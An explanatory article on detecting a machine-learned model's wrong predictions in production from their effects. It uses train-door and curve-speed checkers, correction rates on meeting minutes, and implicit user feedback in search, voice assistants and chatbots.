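# Detecting wrong predictions through user reactions and independent sensors

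## Why wrong predictions are often detected by their effects

A machine-learned model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It takes an input, such as a sound recording or a camera image, and returns a *prediction*, such as a transcript, the position of an obstacle or a speed for a train. Any output of a model is called a prediction, even if it describes the present. The people who run the system usually have no correct answers to compare predictions with, but they can watch what happens afterwards. For example, a user of a voice assistant rephrases a request, a driver takes the wheel back from an automated car, or a pressure sensor in a door registers a body that the camera system missed. Such events tend to follow wrong predictions, so engineers use them to count mistakes and, when there is time, to limit the damage.

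A *wrong prediction* is a model output that does not match the fact or need it should match. A *failure* occurs when the whole system does not do what it must do in the world. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building software around learned models, illustrates the difference with train doors. A vision model checks the doorway for people, and the doors close when it detects nobody. If the model misses a passenger, its prediction is wrong, but the doors trap the passenger only if the door's pressure sensor also fails or an operator has manually switched off the safety system. In a well-designed system, most wrong predictions therefore cause no failure, so someone who waits for accidents will learn about few of the model's mistakes.

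### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before learned models were common. To test a program, they give it an input and then have to decide whether the output is right. An *oracle* is any procedure for deciding that, and it may be partial or fallible. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey that drew on 694 publications, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Researchers have made great progress in generating test inputs automatically but much less in checking outputs automatically, so a person often has to do the checking, which delays the rest of the testing.

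The survey also defines an oracle D as a partial function that returns true or false for some observed behaviours and nothing for others. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1. The ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that is always right, which testers cannot have except in trivial cases. D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it accepts everything that is right. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

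Of the publications on test oracles that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concern oracles that come from a formal specification, and 245 concern oracles that testers derive from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 deal with implicit oracles, such as the rule that a program should not crash. The remaining 56 deal with what to do when there is no automatic oracle, where the last resort is a person with informal expectations about what the program should do.

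Most test oracles are less useful for learned models. Kästner compares two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description cites the section of the tax code from which a tester could work out the right figure. The other transcribes speech, and its description mentions only the text spoken in the audio file, without specifying which transcripts are good enough. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down the rule. The implicit oracle, which detects failures such as crashes, doesn't help either, because a bad transcript does not cause a crash.

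Testers can still use a limited form of derived oracle, the *metamorphic relation*, which is a property that should hold between the outputs for related inputs. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) lists 21 of them for learning systems. One is that reordering the attributes in the training data should not change what the model learns. A violated relation is evidence of a fault, but an intact one proves little, because a model can be wrong in the same way before and after the change.

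Developers have data instead of a specification. Before release, they set aside labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer, and count how often the model agrees. Live inputs have no labels, and accuracy on the test data doesn't show which live outputs are wrong. In Kästner's example, an obstacle detector with an average accuracy of 99.99 percent still misses wheelchair users every time. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), a tutorial on neural networks that interpret images and other sensor data, describes the same problem. While such a network is running, nobody can look up whether an object is really there, so a missed pedestrian, a ghost object, a wrong category or a wrong size can't be detected directly.

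### Why a direct check is usually missing

In the chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner argues that checking a prediction directly is usually hard, since "otherwise we might not need the prediction in the first place". If an inexpensive device could detect in time whether a person stands in the doorway, the railway would connect the doors to it and drop the model. The pressure sensor can't replace the camera because it registers a passenger only once the door is pressing on them, and the camera is there to act earlier. Detecting wrong predictions therefore has to rely on how users react or on independent observation of the outcome.

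His invented example of a transcription start-up applies the same reasoning to cost. Human transcribers charged about $1.50 a minute and took several days. A researcher with forty interviews of forty to ninety minutes each would have paid between $2,400 and $5,400. A human transcript would be a good oracle for the machine's transcript, but a customer who bought one for every recording would have no use for the machine. So the company learns about mistakes when customers complain. One sends in medical diagnoses that the system transcribed wrongly with high confidence. Another writes a blog post about barely intelligible transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular. Customers who were served just as badly but left without complaining would show up only in retention figures, which the company has just begun to collect.

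Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Splitting a large number into its prime factors can take a computer a very long time, but multiplying the factors back together takes a moment (for example, 83 × 97 = 8,051). A program can check that a proposed timetable never puts two classes in one room, and proof-checking software can check a formal proof line by line, whatever its source. For tasks like these, checking the answer directly is better than waiting for its effects. But a direct check covers only the requirements that somebody has managed to state. A timetable without clashes may still be unworkable for the people who use it, and the school will learn this from their complaints.

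In other cases, the outcome is recorded later as a matter of course. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses as a test case a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. After two weeks, the hospital's records show whether the patient died. This is too late for that patient's doctors, who could not wait for the outcome, but it still lets the hospital estimate the model's error rate, although treatment may have changed the outcome in the meantime.

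An oracle that is too expensive to use on every prediction may still be affordable for a few. An *audit sample* is a random sample of predictions that people check by the best available method. For example, the transcription company could pay for a human transcript of one recording in a hundred. This wouldn't help the customers whose recordings weren't sampled, but it would show how well a cheaper signal works. Kästner's argument therefore applies most strongly to checks that must be reliable, affordable for each prediction and ready before anyone acts on the output. Engineers who can give up one of those conditions often have a direct check for part of the job.

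### A doer and a checker on a train

Safety engineers have a standard design, called *doer and checker*, for systems that act on their own predictions. One component acts, and a second monitors the results and can intervene. The doer may be unreliable as long as the checker can evaluate its work to some degree. If the checker detects a mistake, it can supply a different output, fall back on something safe but less desirable, or shut the system down.

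Kästner's main example is a driverless train. A learned model, the doer, sets the speed. When a separate gyro sensor detects that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve, a safety controller applies the brakes. The controller responds to the speed command's effect on the train without inspecting the command itself.

The physics explains why this is attractive. A train that moves at speed v round a curve of radius r accelerates towards the centre of the curve at

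a = v²/r.

Suppose a model sets the speed for a track curve with a radius of 200 metres. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the sideways acceleration is 400/200, or 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity. If the model outputs 30 m/s, the acceleration is 900/200, or 4.5 m/s², so a 50% increase in speed more than doubles it. To judge the speed command itself, the controller would need to know the curve's radius and how steeply the track is banked, because banking lets gravity offset part of the effect. That is much of what the model had to work out in the first place. An onboard sensor measures the resulting acceleration, which already reflects the radius and banking, so the controller needs only a limit to compare it with, say 3 m/s².

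Detecting a wrong prediction by its effects takes longer. *Signal delay* is the time from the prediction to the moment the signal is available, and here the signal only becomes available once the train is already in the curve and going too fast. Suppose the train then brakes at 1 m/s². It has to slow from 30 to about 24.5 m/s to bring the sideways acceleration back to 3 m/s², which takes five and a half seconds and 150 metres of track. The limit therefore has to be far enough below the tipping point that the train doesn't tip over in those 150 metres. Cheng and colleagues describe the same problem for a car that no longer detects an object. The car keeps moving until the monitor detects the error, and if that takes too long, full braking can no longer prevent the collision.

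The train's lean also reveals only some wrong predictions. A wrong speed on a straight stretch produces no lean, and a speed that is far too low makes the train late without tilting it. A strong gust or a broken suspension can also tilt a train whose speed was right. Braking is still sensible then, but the alarm wrongly suggests that the model made an error. A checker can therefore be very good at preventing one kind of failure but poor at counting wrong predictions, and an engineer who wants it to do both should score it separately for each. The same is true of the pressure sensor in the door. Both designs are also vulnerable to a *common cause*, a single condition, such as a loss of power, that makes the model and its checker fail together.

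### Scoring a signal against the truth

The lean of a train and a rephrased question are both *indirect signals*, observations that tend to accompany a wrong prediction without showing directly that it is wrong. *Implicit feedback* is an indirect signal that comes from what users do after an output, such as rephrasing, editing or leaving, rather than from a rating they give. Any indirect signal is a fallible oracle, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* identifies two ways a tester can go wrong when relying on one. The tester can believe that a program passed when it did something wrong (a miss), or that it failed when it behaved properly (a false alarm). Comparing the signal with the truth gives four cases, with a letter for the number of predictions in each.

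| | Prediction is wrong | Prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Signal fires | a (hit) | b (false alarm) |
| Signal stays silent | c (miss) | d (correct silence) |

Four measures describe how good a signal is:

- The *detection rate*, a/(a + c), is the share of wrong predictions on which the signal fires. Other fields call it sensitivity or recall.
- The *false alarm rate*, b/(b + d), is the share of correct predictions on which the signal fires, or one minus what medical statisticians call specificity.
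- *Alarm precision*, a/(a + b), is the share of alarms that point to a wrong prediction.
- *Coverage* is the share of all predictions for which the signal could fire at all.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that trigger an alarm, while alarm precision is the share of alarms triggered by wrong predictions. When wrong predictions are rare, most of a signal's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. A signal's coverage can also be limited. If a train makes a tenth of its speed decisions in curves, the lean signal covers at most a tenth of them, and every wrong speed on straight track counts in cell c.

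Barr and colleagues' formal terms "sound" and "complete" fit the same table if silence counts as acceptance. A sound oracle has no misses, so c is zero, and a complete oracle has no false alarms, so b is zero. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that raises the alarm at every prediction is sound.

Filling in the table requires auditing a sample of predictions, including some that triggered no signal. The transcription company that investigates every complaint learns a and b, which give it alarm precision, but learns nothing about c. Even if it finds that nearly all its complaints are justified, it can't tell whether they cover most of the bad transcripts or one in fifty.

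### Monitors that use only the model and its inputs

Some monitors work without observing a prediction's effects. An unusual-input check compares a new input with the training data and raises an alarm if it looks different, as a very dark or blurry image might. A confidence check uses the model's score for its own answer. A disagreement check looks for inputs on which several models, or several variants of one, differ. All three give results almost at once and cover nearly every prediction, unlike most effects, but none includes an observation of what is true. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. In around 4,000 cases the classifier named a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. An unusual-input check might well have caught the clothing, but such a check can also reject odd inputs that the model handles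 correctly and pass ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong. A disagreement check can miss errors because models that learn from the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

A recent method shows how far disagreement can go. Nguyen and colleagues call theirs D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. They train a network whose last layer yields a range of plausible outputs for each input, so that they can draw many alternative sets of answers from it. For a batch of m unlabelled inputs they compute, for each alternative set, the share of inputs on which it differs from the model's main answer, and they keep the largest share. Repeating this on batches of familiar data gives a reference distribution. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when a new batch scores above a high quantile of that distribution. With the quantile set to allow alarms on about 10 percent of familiar batches,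 they tried the method on three public datasets where the model's accuracy was known to have dropped:

| Dataset | Detection rate, batches of 10 | Detection rate, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 74% |
| Slides of lymph node tissue (Camelyon17) | 89% | 99% |

The results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at batches of 50. Nguyen and colleagues consider this noise a shortcoming. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, D3M raised few alarms, as a hospital would want, because the model's accuracy hardly changed even though the patients changed over time.

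These percentages are shares of deteriorated batches, not detection rates for wrong predictions like those in the table above. An alarm means that the model has probably become worse on the hospital's current patients, but it doesn't identify which patients the model got wrong. The method also isn't designed to find mistakes that the model has made at a steady rate since its first day, because the model was already making them on the familiar data used for the reference distribution.

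## Choosing an effect to observe

A wrong prediction usually has more than one effect that an engineer could watch to detect it. To compare these effects before choosing one, the engineer can name the failure that matters, write down the chain of events from the prediction to that failure, mark each point where the system could record something, and ask what else could produce the same record.

### From the prediction to something visible

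Kästner's example of a video-conferencing company that adds automatic meeting minutes suits this exercise. Software transcribes the meeting, and a large language model writes a summary with the decisions and the tasks people agreed to do. Later the company wants to file those tasks in its customers' ticketing systems.

Suppose Ana agrees in a meeting to send a contract by Friday, and the summary leaves this out. The failure that matters is that the contract goes out late. Naming it first keeps the engineer from measuring something easier, such as whether users like the tone of the summaries. The chain then looks like this:

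| Link in the chain | What the company could record | What else could produce the same record |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits the task | Fewer tasks per summary | Meetings in which people agreed to less |
| The system files no ticket | Fewer tickets | A broken connection to the ticketing system |
| The host notices and adds the task | An edit to the summary | A task that the host thought of after the meeting |
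| Ana forgets the contract | A complaint about the minutes | A complaint about something else in them |
| The customer loses patience with the product | A cancelled subscription | The price, or a competitor's offer |

Records from the end of the chain are closest to the harm, but they arrive late, and changes in them have many possible causes. Kästner notes that better summaries may take days, weeks or months to bring in new subscriptions, while the time users spend looking at summaries can change within minutes. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with people who run learned models at work. One participant, from an e-commerce company, complained that its business figures came "all the way at the end", so the team could rarely trace a movement in them to a change in the model.

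Records from the start of the chain arrive immediately, but they don't show whether anyone was harmed. An edit by the host is a compromise, because it comes soon after the mistake and from somebody who was in the meeting and knows what Ana promised.

A rule, such as a threshold above which a bank blocks a payment, often turns a prediction into an action. The rule can be wrong even when the model is right. One participant told Leest and colleagues that his team probably had a hundred times as many rules as models. Another described settings that were technically valid and caused no error message but led to the wrong action. An engineer who sees a bad action therefore has to check the rule before concluding that the prediction was wrong.

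Comparing groups of users can help separate the possible causes of a change. One team in the focus groups saw its model's predictions shift and looked at each customer group separately. All the groups had changed, though in different ways, which suggested a fault inside the system, and the team eventually found an outage in a service that supplied it with data. A public holiday in one country would have changed only that country's figures. The team also reduced its false alarms by treating a shift as important only if several measures change together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. It may therefore overlook a fault that affects only one measure.

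Ordinary software monitoring doesn't cover this chain. Weichbrodt (2023), a consultant who has run more than 30 models in production, recommends starting with four measures: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail and how heavily they load the servers. She chooses them because they are symptoms that users feel. When a summary omits Ana's contract, it still arrives on time and the request doesn't fail, so all four measures stay normal. She therefore recommends monitoring the model as a separate step.

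### Ways to collect the signal

The simplest method is to store a prediction, such as tomorrow's weather or the winner of a game, and wait to compare it with what happens. This is accurate but can be slow. Checking a model's estimate of a house's value may take years, until the owner sells. In medical imaging, the delay can be fairly short if doctors order further tests after the model's prognosis. Waiting also works less well when the prediction changes the outcome, as when a forecast of rising air fares makes people buy early.

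When the outcome is an event that may never happen, the company has to decide how long to wait for it. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) gives the example of recommendation systems, which usually label a suggestion as bad if nobody clicks on it within a set time. A short window gives results sooner but labels some suggestions as bad before their clicks arrive. Twitter's advertising team found in early 2021 that most clicks on ads came within five minutes, but some came hours later. Suppose users eventually click on 20 of 1,000 ads, 15 of them within five minutes. A five-minute window would give a click rate of 1.5% instead of 2% and label five good suggestions as bad. A longer window reduces the error, but some clicks will arrive after any deadline.

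The company can also pay people to label a random sample, the audit sample described earlier. Kästner points out that people who could label the training data can usually label live data too. For the meeting minutes, they would read the transcript and list the tasks themselves. If they check 400 summaries and find mistakes in 40, the true share of faulty summaries is probably between 7% and 13%. That is precise enough for many decisions, but the labelling is expensive to keep up for years, and it lets strangers read what people said in meetings.

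Asking users takes less work. They were in the meeting, so they can judge whether the list of tasks is complete. Asking about every summary would annoy them, and Kästner suggests that in a heavily used system one question per ten thousand predictions may be enough. A lightly used system would get too few answers at that rate. Even a company that produces a million summaries a day would ask only 100 questions and get 20 answers if a fifth of the users responded. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't.

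A complaint button lets users report problems without interrupting them. Users of the minutes might press "inaccurate", "too long" or "not useful". The company can't calculate accuracy from complaints alone, but it can track the complaint rate over time or compare the rates for two models. How much complaints reveal depends on who notices the mistakes. On a blog platform with a profanity filter, people complain when the filter blocks their harmless comments, and readers complain when it lets offensive ones through, so the platform can learn about both kinds of mistake. But nobody will complain that a summary omits a task if everyone has forgotten the task.

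Someone other than a user may notice the error. The client waiting for Ana's contract never sees the minutes, but may be the first to learn that something went wrong. A company therefore also needs a way for outsiders to contact it.

Corrections contain more information than complaints. When a host deletes an irrelevant paragraph or adds a missing task before sharing the minutes, the edit shows where the model went wrong and often what it should have written. Other reactions require more interpretation. A host who stops sharing the automatic minutes and writes her own may be dissatisfied with the automatic ones. If the system displays tasks on the screen during the meeting and a speaker states nearly the same task twice, the model may have recorded it wrongly the first time. A viewer who watches a recommended film to the end probably got a better recommendation than one who stops after a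 few minutes, although the second viewer may have been interrupted. Before a company lets a model act, it can also run the model without acting on its output and compare that output with what a human operator does.

Kästner compares such methods by accuracy, reliability, cost and latency. Coverage deserves a separate column, because a signal can be very accurate on the few predictions it reaches. So does independence from the model, meaning how far the observation would have been the same if nobody had seen the model's output. The methods compare roughly as follows:

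| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Signal delay | Cost | Independence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the outcome | High | Every prediction with a recorded outcome | Minutes to years | Low if the records exist | High, unless the prediction changes the outcome |
| Labelling a sample | High | The sample only | Days | High | High if labellers don't see the model's output |
| Asking users | Fairly high | Users who answer | Minutes to days | Low, but it interrupts people | Medium, because users judge an answer they have seen |
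| Complaints | Fair when one arrives, poor when none does | Outputs that somebody sees and can judge | Minutes to weeks | Low, plus the time to read them | Medium |
| Corrections | Fair | Outputs that somebody opens in an editor | Minutes to hours | Low | Fairly low, because users start from the model's text |
| Other reactions | Often poor for a single output | Most outputs that users see | Seconds to weeks | Low | Fairly low |

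No method does well in every column, so developers often use several. For example, they might track a signal that is easy to collect on all traffic and also audit a sample.

### Counting corrections to meeting minutes

Corrections are a reasonable effect to observe for the minutes, because hosts have a motive to fix mistakes before they send the summary to colleagues, and the corrections arrive quickly. Kästner defines such a measure in three parts: what the company wants to know, which data it collects, and how it calculates the answer from that data.

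One measure that he suggests is the share of predictions that users correct within one hour. The company can write it as

R = (summaries with at least one correction within an hour) / (summaries delivered).

The server logs each time it requests a summary from the language model, with a pointer to the transcript. The web editor logs each change, including which summary the user changed and how. Logging the model version and whether anyone opened the summary also helps.

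The formula is harder to apply than it looks, because not every edit is a correction. Suppose the company delivers 1,000 summaries in a day, and users open 700 of them within the hour and edit 210. Counting every edited summary gives a rate of 21%. But hosts also use the minutes to write down things they discussed privately after the call, which the model could not have known. The company can identify many of these additions by comparing the edits with the transcript. It counts an edit as a correction if the user changes or deletes the model's text, or adds something that was said in the meeting. If 90 of the edited summaries contain only additions that were not said in the meeting, the remaining 120 give R = 12%.

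This rule misclassifies some edits. A host may delete an accurate sentence because it would embarrass a colleague, and the company will count the deletion as a correction. If the transcription software missed Ana's promise and the host adds it, the company will find no match in the transcript and classify a real omission as new material. Someone has to read a sample of edits to learn how often these errors happen.

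Summaries that nobody edited are a bigger problem, because the formula counts them as approved even if nobody opened them. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 summaries stayed unopened for the hour. If the company divides by the 700 opened summaries instead, the rate is 17%. The choice of denominator matters when users' habits change. If a better notification leads users to open 900 summaries and they correct them at the same rate as before, the company records about 154 corrections, and R rises from 12% to about 15% although the model is the same. Dividing by opened summaries avoids this error, but it still counts summaries that users opened and didn't fully read. A host may glance at the first line and forward the summary without reading the rest.

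The one-hour window is also a compromise. A host who reads the minutes the next morning and corrects three mistakes contributes nothing to R. Starting the hour when she opens the summary would count her corrections, but the company would have to wait longer for a complete figure.

R is therefore not the model's error rate, so comparing it with accuracy on test data makes little sense. Kästner considers such measures useful mainly for following trends and for comparing models in the same product. If the company randomly gives half its meetings to a new model, both halves have the same editor and similar users, so most of the other causes of edits cancel out. But if the new model writes more fluently, its mistakes may be harder to notice, and its correction rate would then fall even if it made just as many.

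Kästner also charts how often users modified transcripts for five groups. Over two days, four groups stay close to their usual rate, while the fifth jumps halfway through and stays high. The rate itself has no clear meaning, but developers can see from the jump which group to investigate. An average over all five groups would have hidden much of the jump.

### How the interface creates signals

The product's design partly determines which signals exist, and it is easier to plan for them before the product ships. If the company emails the minutes as plain text, hosts will correct them in their own email programs, where the company can't see the changes. Linking to an editor on the company's website would let it record those corrections. Similarly, a speaker can see that a task was misunderstood and repeat it only if the screen displays tasks during the meeting. One banking team told Leest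 and colleagues that it wanted systematic feedback from customers but had nowhere in the product to collect it.

The interface also affects what a signal means. On a social media site that guesses who is in a photo, users may correct the names if the site makes it easy, and perhaps turns it into a game. The site can also notify the people it has tagged, who have a reason to object if they are not in the photo. In the minutes editor, highlighting the words that the model was unsure about would probably lead users to correct those words more often and the model's confident mistakes less often. If the company moves the edit button into a menu, corrections will fall even though the summaries are no better. Engineers who track corrections therefore need to record interface changes alongside model changes.

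Collecting any of these signals reduces privacy. A log of edits to meeting minutes contains what people said, including what the host decided others shouldn't read, and the other participants may not know the log exists. A company that waits for outcomes may have to link its predictions to medical or financial records it would otherwise never need.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, ten of which report privacy or data governance as an obstacle to monitoring. For example, sending live data to an outside monitoring service can breach an organisation's own privacy policy. Six sources offer some remedy, mostly access controls and audit trails for data the organisation has already collected. The review lists safe logging of personal information as an open problem.

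A company can reduce the privacy risk by collecting less data. Kästner recommends stating in a measure's description whether the company samples, anonymises or aggregates the data. The company needs only two counts per day to calculate R, so the server that already holds the minutes could classify each edit, add it to a total and discard the text. But then nobody can check whether the classification was right, or use the corrections to find out what the model gets wrong. The company could still do some of this by keeping the full text for a small sample of users who have agreed to it, although they may hold less sensitive meetings than users who refuse.

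### What teams monitor in practice

Leest and colleagues held seven sessions with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. They asked participants to describe real incidents and how each one was discovered. In six of the seven sessions, teams tracked statistics on the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it classified as positive. Teams in four sessions tracked the actions that followed, and teams in four tracked outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses. Teams in only three sessions compared predictions with outcomes to calculate accuracy.

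Participants in four sessions said that organisational obstacles kept them from capturing outcomes systematically. Some got feedback too late to use it. Others wanted to withhold the model's action in a few cases to see what would happen without it, but regulation or business risk prevented this. Work on new models took priority over expensive experiments that showed only small effects.

In five sessions, teams relied at least partly on people who happened to notice something odd. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant said, and others mentioned an angry phone call. Such reports are also indirect signals, and knowledgeable colleagues may recognise mistakes that no automatic check would find. But nobody knows which predictions they look at, so the team can't estimate how many get checked, and a week without reports may only mean that people were busy.

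The study is small, and the researchers relied on participants' descriptions of their own practice without inspecting dashboards or alert settings. Its findings still agree with *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, an earlier study of industrial practice, which reports that many models in production have no monitoring. Teams that do monitor mainly watch inputs, outputs and decisions.

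The research literature has a similar emphasis. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies, 100 from formal publications and 36 from sources such as blogs and white papers. It found that work on model performance and on *drift*, a change in the statistical pattern of a model's inputs or outputs, is much more mature than work on the responsible use of models, and that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face. When the correct answers are unavailable, teams use drift as a substitute for measuring mistakes.

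Drift is convenient to observe because the company already has the data and needs no cooperation from users. But as Naveed and colleagues argue in their 2026 review, inputs can change without making the model worse, and a model can be wrong even when its inputs haven't changed. The review found comparatively few approaches that use human feedback. Fifteen of its sources report a lack of correct answers as a problem, and eight address it. Ten report difficulty connecting a model's behaviour to business results, and three address it. These counts partly reflect what vendors choose to advertise, since 39 of the 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools.

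There is also little evidence on how well the available methods work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present an approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. A team that adopts one of these signals will therefore usually have to measure the signal's error rates on its own product.

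## Reading user reactions in search, voice assistants and chatbots

Companies that run search engines, voice assistants and chatbots log when users search again, repeat themselves, object or leave. Using these logs to detect failures takes several steps, and each adds errors.

### From a log to a failure signal

Suppose Maria is cooking and asks a voice assistant for a fifteen-minute timer. The speech recognition software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", and the assistant begins to confirm a fifty-minute timer. Maria interrupts with "No, fifteen", and the assistant corrects the timer. A minute later she rereads the recipe and says "Make it twenty minutes", and the assistant changes the timer. Then she asks for jazz, and the music starts. The log now contains four requests, and only the first led to a wrong output.

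Developers first have to group the requests into tasks. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how this was done for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The method uses *sessions*, which are runs of consecutive requests by one user. A session can contain several tasks, such as setting a timer and playing music. If developers start a new session after every thirty-second pause, they separate tasks more cleanly but lose the link between a bad answer and a retry a minute later.

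Next, software looks for reactions that suggest dissatisfaction. Park and colleagues list several: stopping the assistant, talking over it, leaving a task unfinished, expressing frustration, rephrasing the request, or starting the next one with words like "no" or "I said". Software can detect rephrasing by counting the words that two requests share, or by using a neural network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. It is harder to tell whether a user has abandoned a task, because people also fall silent after a good answer. But if the assistant replied that it didn't know the answer and the user then left, the request probably failed.

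The software then has to assign each reaction to an earlier output. "No, fifteen" is the second request in Maria's log, but it is evidence about the output for the first request. Most systems assign a reaction to the output just before it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) makes this assumption for chatbots and acknowledges that users sometimes want to revise an older answer. For example, a programmer may discover after six messages that the code from the second never worked.

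The last step is to separate errors from changed wishes. "Make it twenty minutes" resembles the previous request, comes soon after it and replaces its result, but the fifteen-minute timer was right when Maria asked for it. A rule that treats every similar follow-up as a sign of failure would raise one correct alarm and one false one here. Comparing the numbers in the transcript doesn't help, because the software wrote "fifty" where Maria said "fifteen", so the correction from fifty to fifteen looks just like the change from fifteen to twenty. Her reactions to the confirmations are better clues, because she interrupted the first and said "no" but let the second finish. Someone who listened to the recording could settle the question.

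### Clicks and dwell time in search

Search engine developers used such signals long before chatbots became common. A click suggests that a result looked relevant, and *dwell time*, the time a user spends on the page before returning to the results, suggests whether it was relevant. If someone comes back after five seconds and clicks on another result, the first page probably disappointed them. But someone who only wanted a shop's opening hours may also leave after five seconds, or read the hours on the results page and click on nothing.

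Clicks also suffer from *position bias*, meaning that users click on results near the top partly because they are more likely to look at them. If two results are equally good, 30% of the users who look at either one might click on it. But if all users look at the first result and only 20% look at the fifth, the first gets clicks from 30% of all users and the fifth from 6%. A developer who judged quality by clicks alone would conclude that the first result is five times better. If the search engine then ranks results by clicks, it will keep the fifth result below the first, where fewer users will see it.

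Comparing a click with the results the user skipped reduces position bias. When someone clicks on the third result and skips the two above it, they have probably seen all three, so the click is some evidence that the third looked better. The search engine can also swap two results for a random share of users. If the same position still gets the clicks after the swap, the position explains them.

A voice assistant usually gives only one answer, so position bias doesn't arise, but users also have no other answer to choose. Developers have to infer what the user would have preferred from the next request.

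### Rephrasing at Alexa's scale

Park and colleagues wanted to improve the part of Alexa that interprets a transcribed request. For "Play a song by Taylor Swift", it should output the domain (music), the intent (play a song) and the details (the artist's name). They already had two detectors, one for dissatisfied users and one for rephrased requests. Each had an F1 score above 0.70. This score combines a detector's precision P with its recall R (its detection rate):

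F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A detector that gets 70% on both measures, for instance, has an F1 score of 0.70.

The researchers applied the detectors to a large sample of live traffic, which gave them more than 100 million training examples, including over 10 million requests with a dissatisfied user. Many of these users were dissatisfied for reasons unrelated to how their request was interpreted. To filter them out, the researchers trained a model to predict dissatisfaction from the same information that the interpreter receives. If the model can predict dissatisfaction for a certain kind of request, the problem is probably systematic and the interpreter has enough information to learn a better response. The filter removes cases where a user changed their mind, because these are hard to predict, but it also removes genuine errors that are too rare to form a pattern. From a sample of over a million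 requests with dissatisfied users, it kept about 300,000.

Trained annotators then looked for the cause of the trouble in 1,000 requests from before the filter and 1,000 from after it, with equal numbers from ten domains:

| Cause found by annotators | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition transcribed the words wrongly | 29.8% | 29.1% |
| The interpreter misread a request | 14.3% | 39.0% |
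| Alexa understood the request but responded badly | 24.8% | 11.3% |
| Annotators could not tell | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The signal's precision depends on which component it is used to monitor. Before filtering, annotators found a fault somewhere in the system behind 69% of the alarms, but a mistake by the interpreter behind only 14%.

To find the right interpretation of a failed request, Park and colleagues looked for a rephrased version that worked in the same session. They assumed that its interpretation was also right for the original. In one example, a user asked about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replied that there were no missions near Long Beach. The user then asked about the weather in San Diego and got a forecast. The two requests have different wording and place names, but both need the weather service, so a model can learn from the pair.

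The assumption is wrong when the user gives up and asks for something else. Another user asked for *Wings of Fire*, learned that Alexa had no free version, and then asked for the song *Me*. Software that mistook the second request for a rephrase of the first would record the song as the correct answer to the first request.

The researchers trained a second model on more than 8 million pairs of failed and successful requests to choose a better interpretation for each failure. Annotators compared 1,000 of its choices with the original interpretations. They judged 399 better, 77 worse and 365 equally good or bad, and could not decide on the rest. Retraining the system on this data left its interpretations unchanged for over 99% of requests. Annotators also compared the old and new versions on 2,000 requests where they differed. They preferred the new version in 367 cases and the old one in 196,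 and most of the others were ties.

In a live experiment with over 100 million requests, the share that the detector marked as dissatisfied fell from 72.9% to 42.2% among requests that the two versions treated differently. The same detector had supplied the training labels, so the system could have learned to avoid the reactions that the detector recognises without becoming equally better at meeting requests. The annotators' judgement is more independent, and it supports a real but smaller gain.

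### How often chatbot users give feedback

Chatbot users can explain what went wrong in whole sentences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, measured how often they do. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. After removing offensive conversations and those not in English, 223 were left. Of these, 77 contained feedback, and some contained it more than once:

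| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The user repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| The user asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| The user points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| The user points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| The user praises or thanks the chatbot | "Thank you!" | 9 |

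These types differ in how strongly they point to a wrong answer. "That's incorrect" is direct evidence of an error, although the user may be mistaken. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" may have found an error or may only want reassurance. Earlier work included a type in which the user ignores an error and carries on. The researchers left it out because nobody can recognise it without knowing that the answer was wrong.

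About a third of these conversations contain feedback, but all of them have at least two user messages. The researchers also ran an automatic detector on the whole collection of a million conversations. It flagged feedback in 115,312 of the 334,319 conversations with at least two user messages, which is 34% of those but only about 12% of the collection. In the other two thirds of the collection, the user left after one answer and may or may not have been satisfied. The figure also depends on what counts as feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another dataset, WildFeedback, in which under 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contain any.

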